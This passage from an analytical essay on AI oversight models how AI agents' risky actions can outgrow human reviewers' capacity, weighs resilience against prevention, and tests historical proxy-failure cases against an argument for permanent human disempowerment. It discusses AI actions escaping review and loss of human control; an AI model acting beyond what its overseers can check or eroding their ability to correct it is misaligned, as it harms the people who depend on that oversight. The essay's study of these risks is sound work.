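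Suppose AI agents take 1,000 risky actions a day and reviewers can check 5,000. Each month, the daily number of actions rises by 100 and review capacity rises by 50. The gap between actions and capacity starts at −4,000 and rises by 50 a month, so reviewers can check everything for 80 months. If the agents instead start at 10,000 actions a day and both figures rise by 100 a month, the gap stays at 5,000, and reviewers initially miss half of the actions.

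The shape of the growth also matters. In the first example, if the number of actions doubled every six months, it would exceed the reviewers' capacity after about 15 months instead of 80. A comfortable margin today is therefore weak evidence that the margin will last through next year, unless we also know how fast the demand for oversight is growing. As Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate this margin for AI as a whole.

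### Resilience as an alternative to prevention

Kapoor and colleagues favour several kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If anyone can download a model, preventing its misuse at the source becomes much harder, so society has to be able to withstand some attacks.

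Resilience lengthens the reversibility window, so it can improve the margin even without faster detection. In the earlier calculation, lengthening the window from five years to ten raised the chance of a timely correction from 50 to 79 percent. A hospital could lengthen its window by keeping staff who can work without AI, and a power company could do so by keeping manual controls. People could also use trustworthy AI systems to find and repair the damage other systems cause. As Wildavsky argued, such measures also help with harms nobody has predicted.

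Resilience helps most against accumulative catastrophe, because in that account the danger is the loss of resilience itself. It helps less against gradual disempowerment, because manual controls are of little use if their owners prefer not to use them, or if the institutions that would organize a recovery no longer answer to the public. It offers no protection against human extinction. Kapoor and colleagues are right to call resilience neglected, but it cannot replace prevention for the most extreme outcomes.

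### What the historical cases can support

The records of schools, hospitals, lenders and feeds support the second premise well. Kentucky's state test scores and the VA's reported waits looked good for years while misleading the people in charge. The cases also give some support to the third premise, because targets and rankings spread across whole countries before anyone with the power to change them accepted that they were doing harm. But England's four-hour target apparently saved lives, so optimizing a proxy hard across a whole country does not always end badly.

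These cases give the first premise almost no support. The British government could still lower its target, the VA could drop its 14-day goal, and regulators could rewrite the mortgage rules. The people who suffered permanent harm, such as pupils, patients and borrowers, were not the ones who had to authorize the correction. Meta's feed comes closest to an exception, since the New Mexico judge felt unable to order a change to the ranking, but the obstacle was the law, which a legislature can change.

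This is not very reassuring. Only a society that can still investigate its mistakes will produce case studies of them, so the historical record could not include a recent failure that had destroyed that ability everywhere. The cases therefore cannot show how likely such a failure is.

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an argument for permanent disempowerment has to show that people transfer important decisions to AI, that human agency erodes, that realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and that the loss becomes permanent. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. In the historical cases, institutions handed decisions to a metric and failed for years to notice the harm, which bears on the first two steps. Evidence about the third would have to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether organizations that have handed a task to AI can still take it back.
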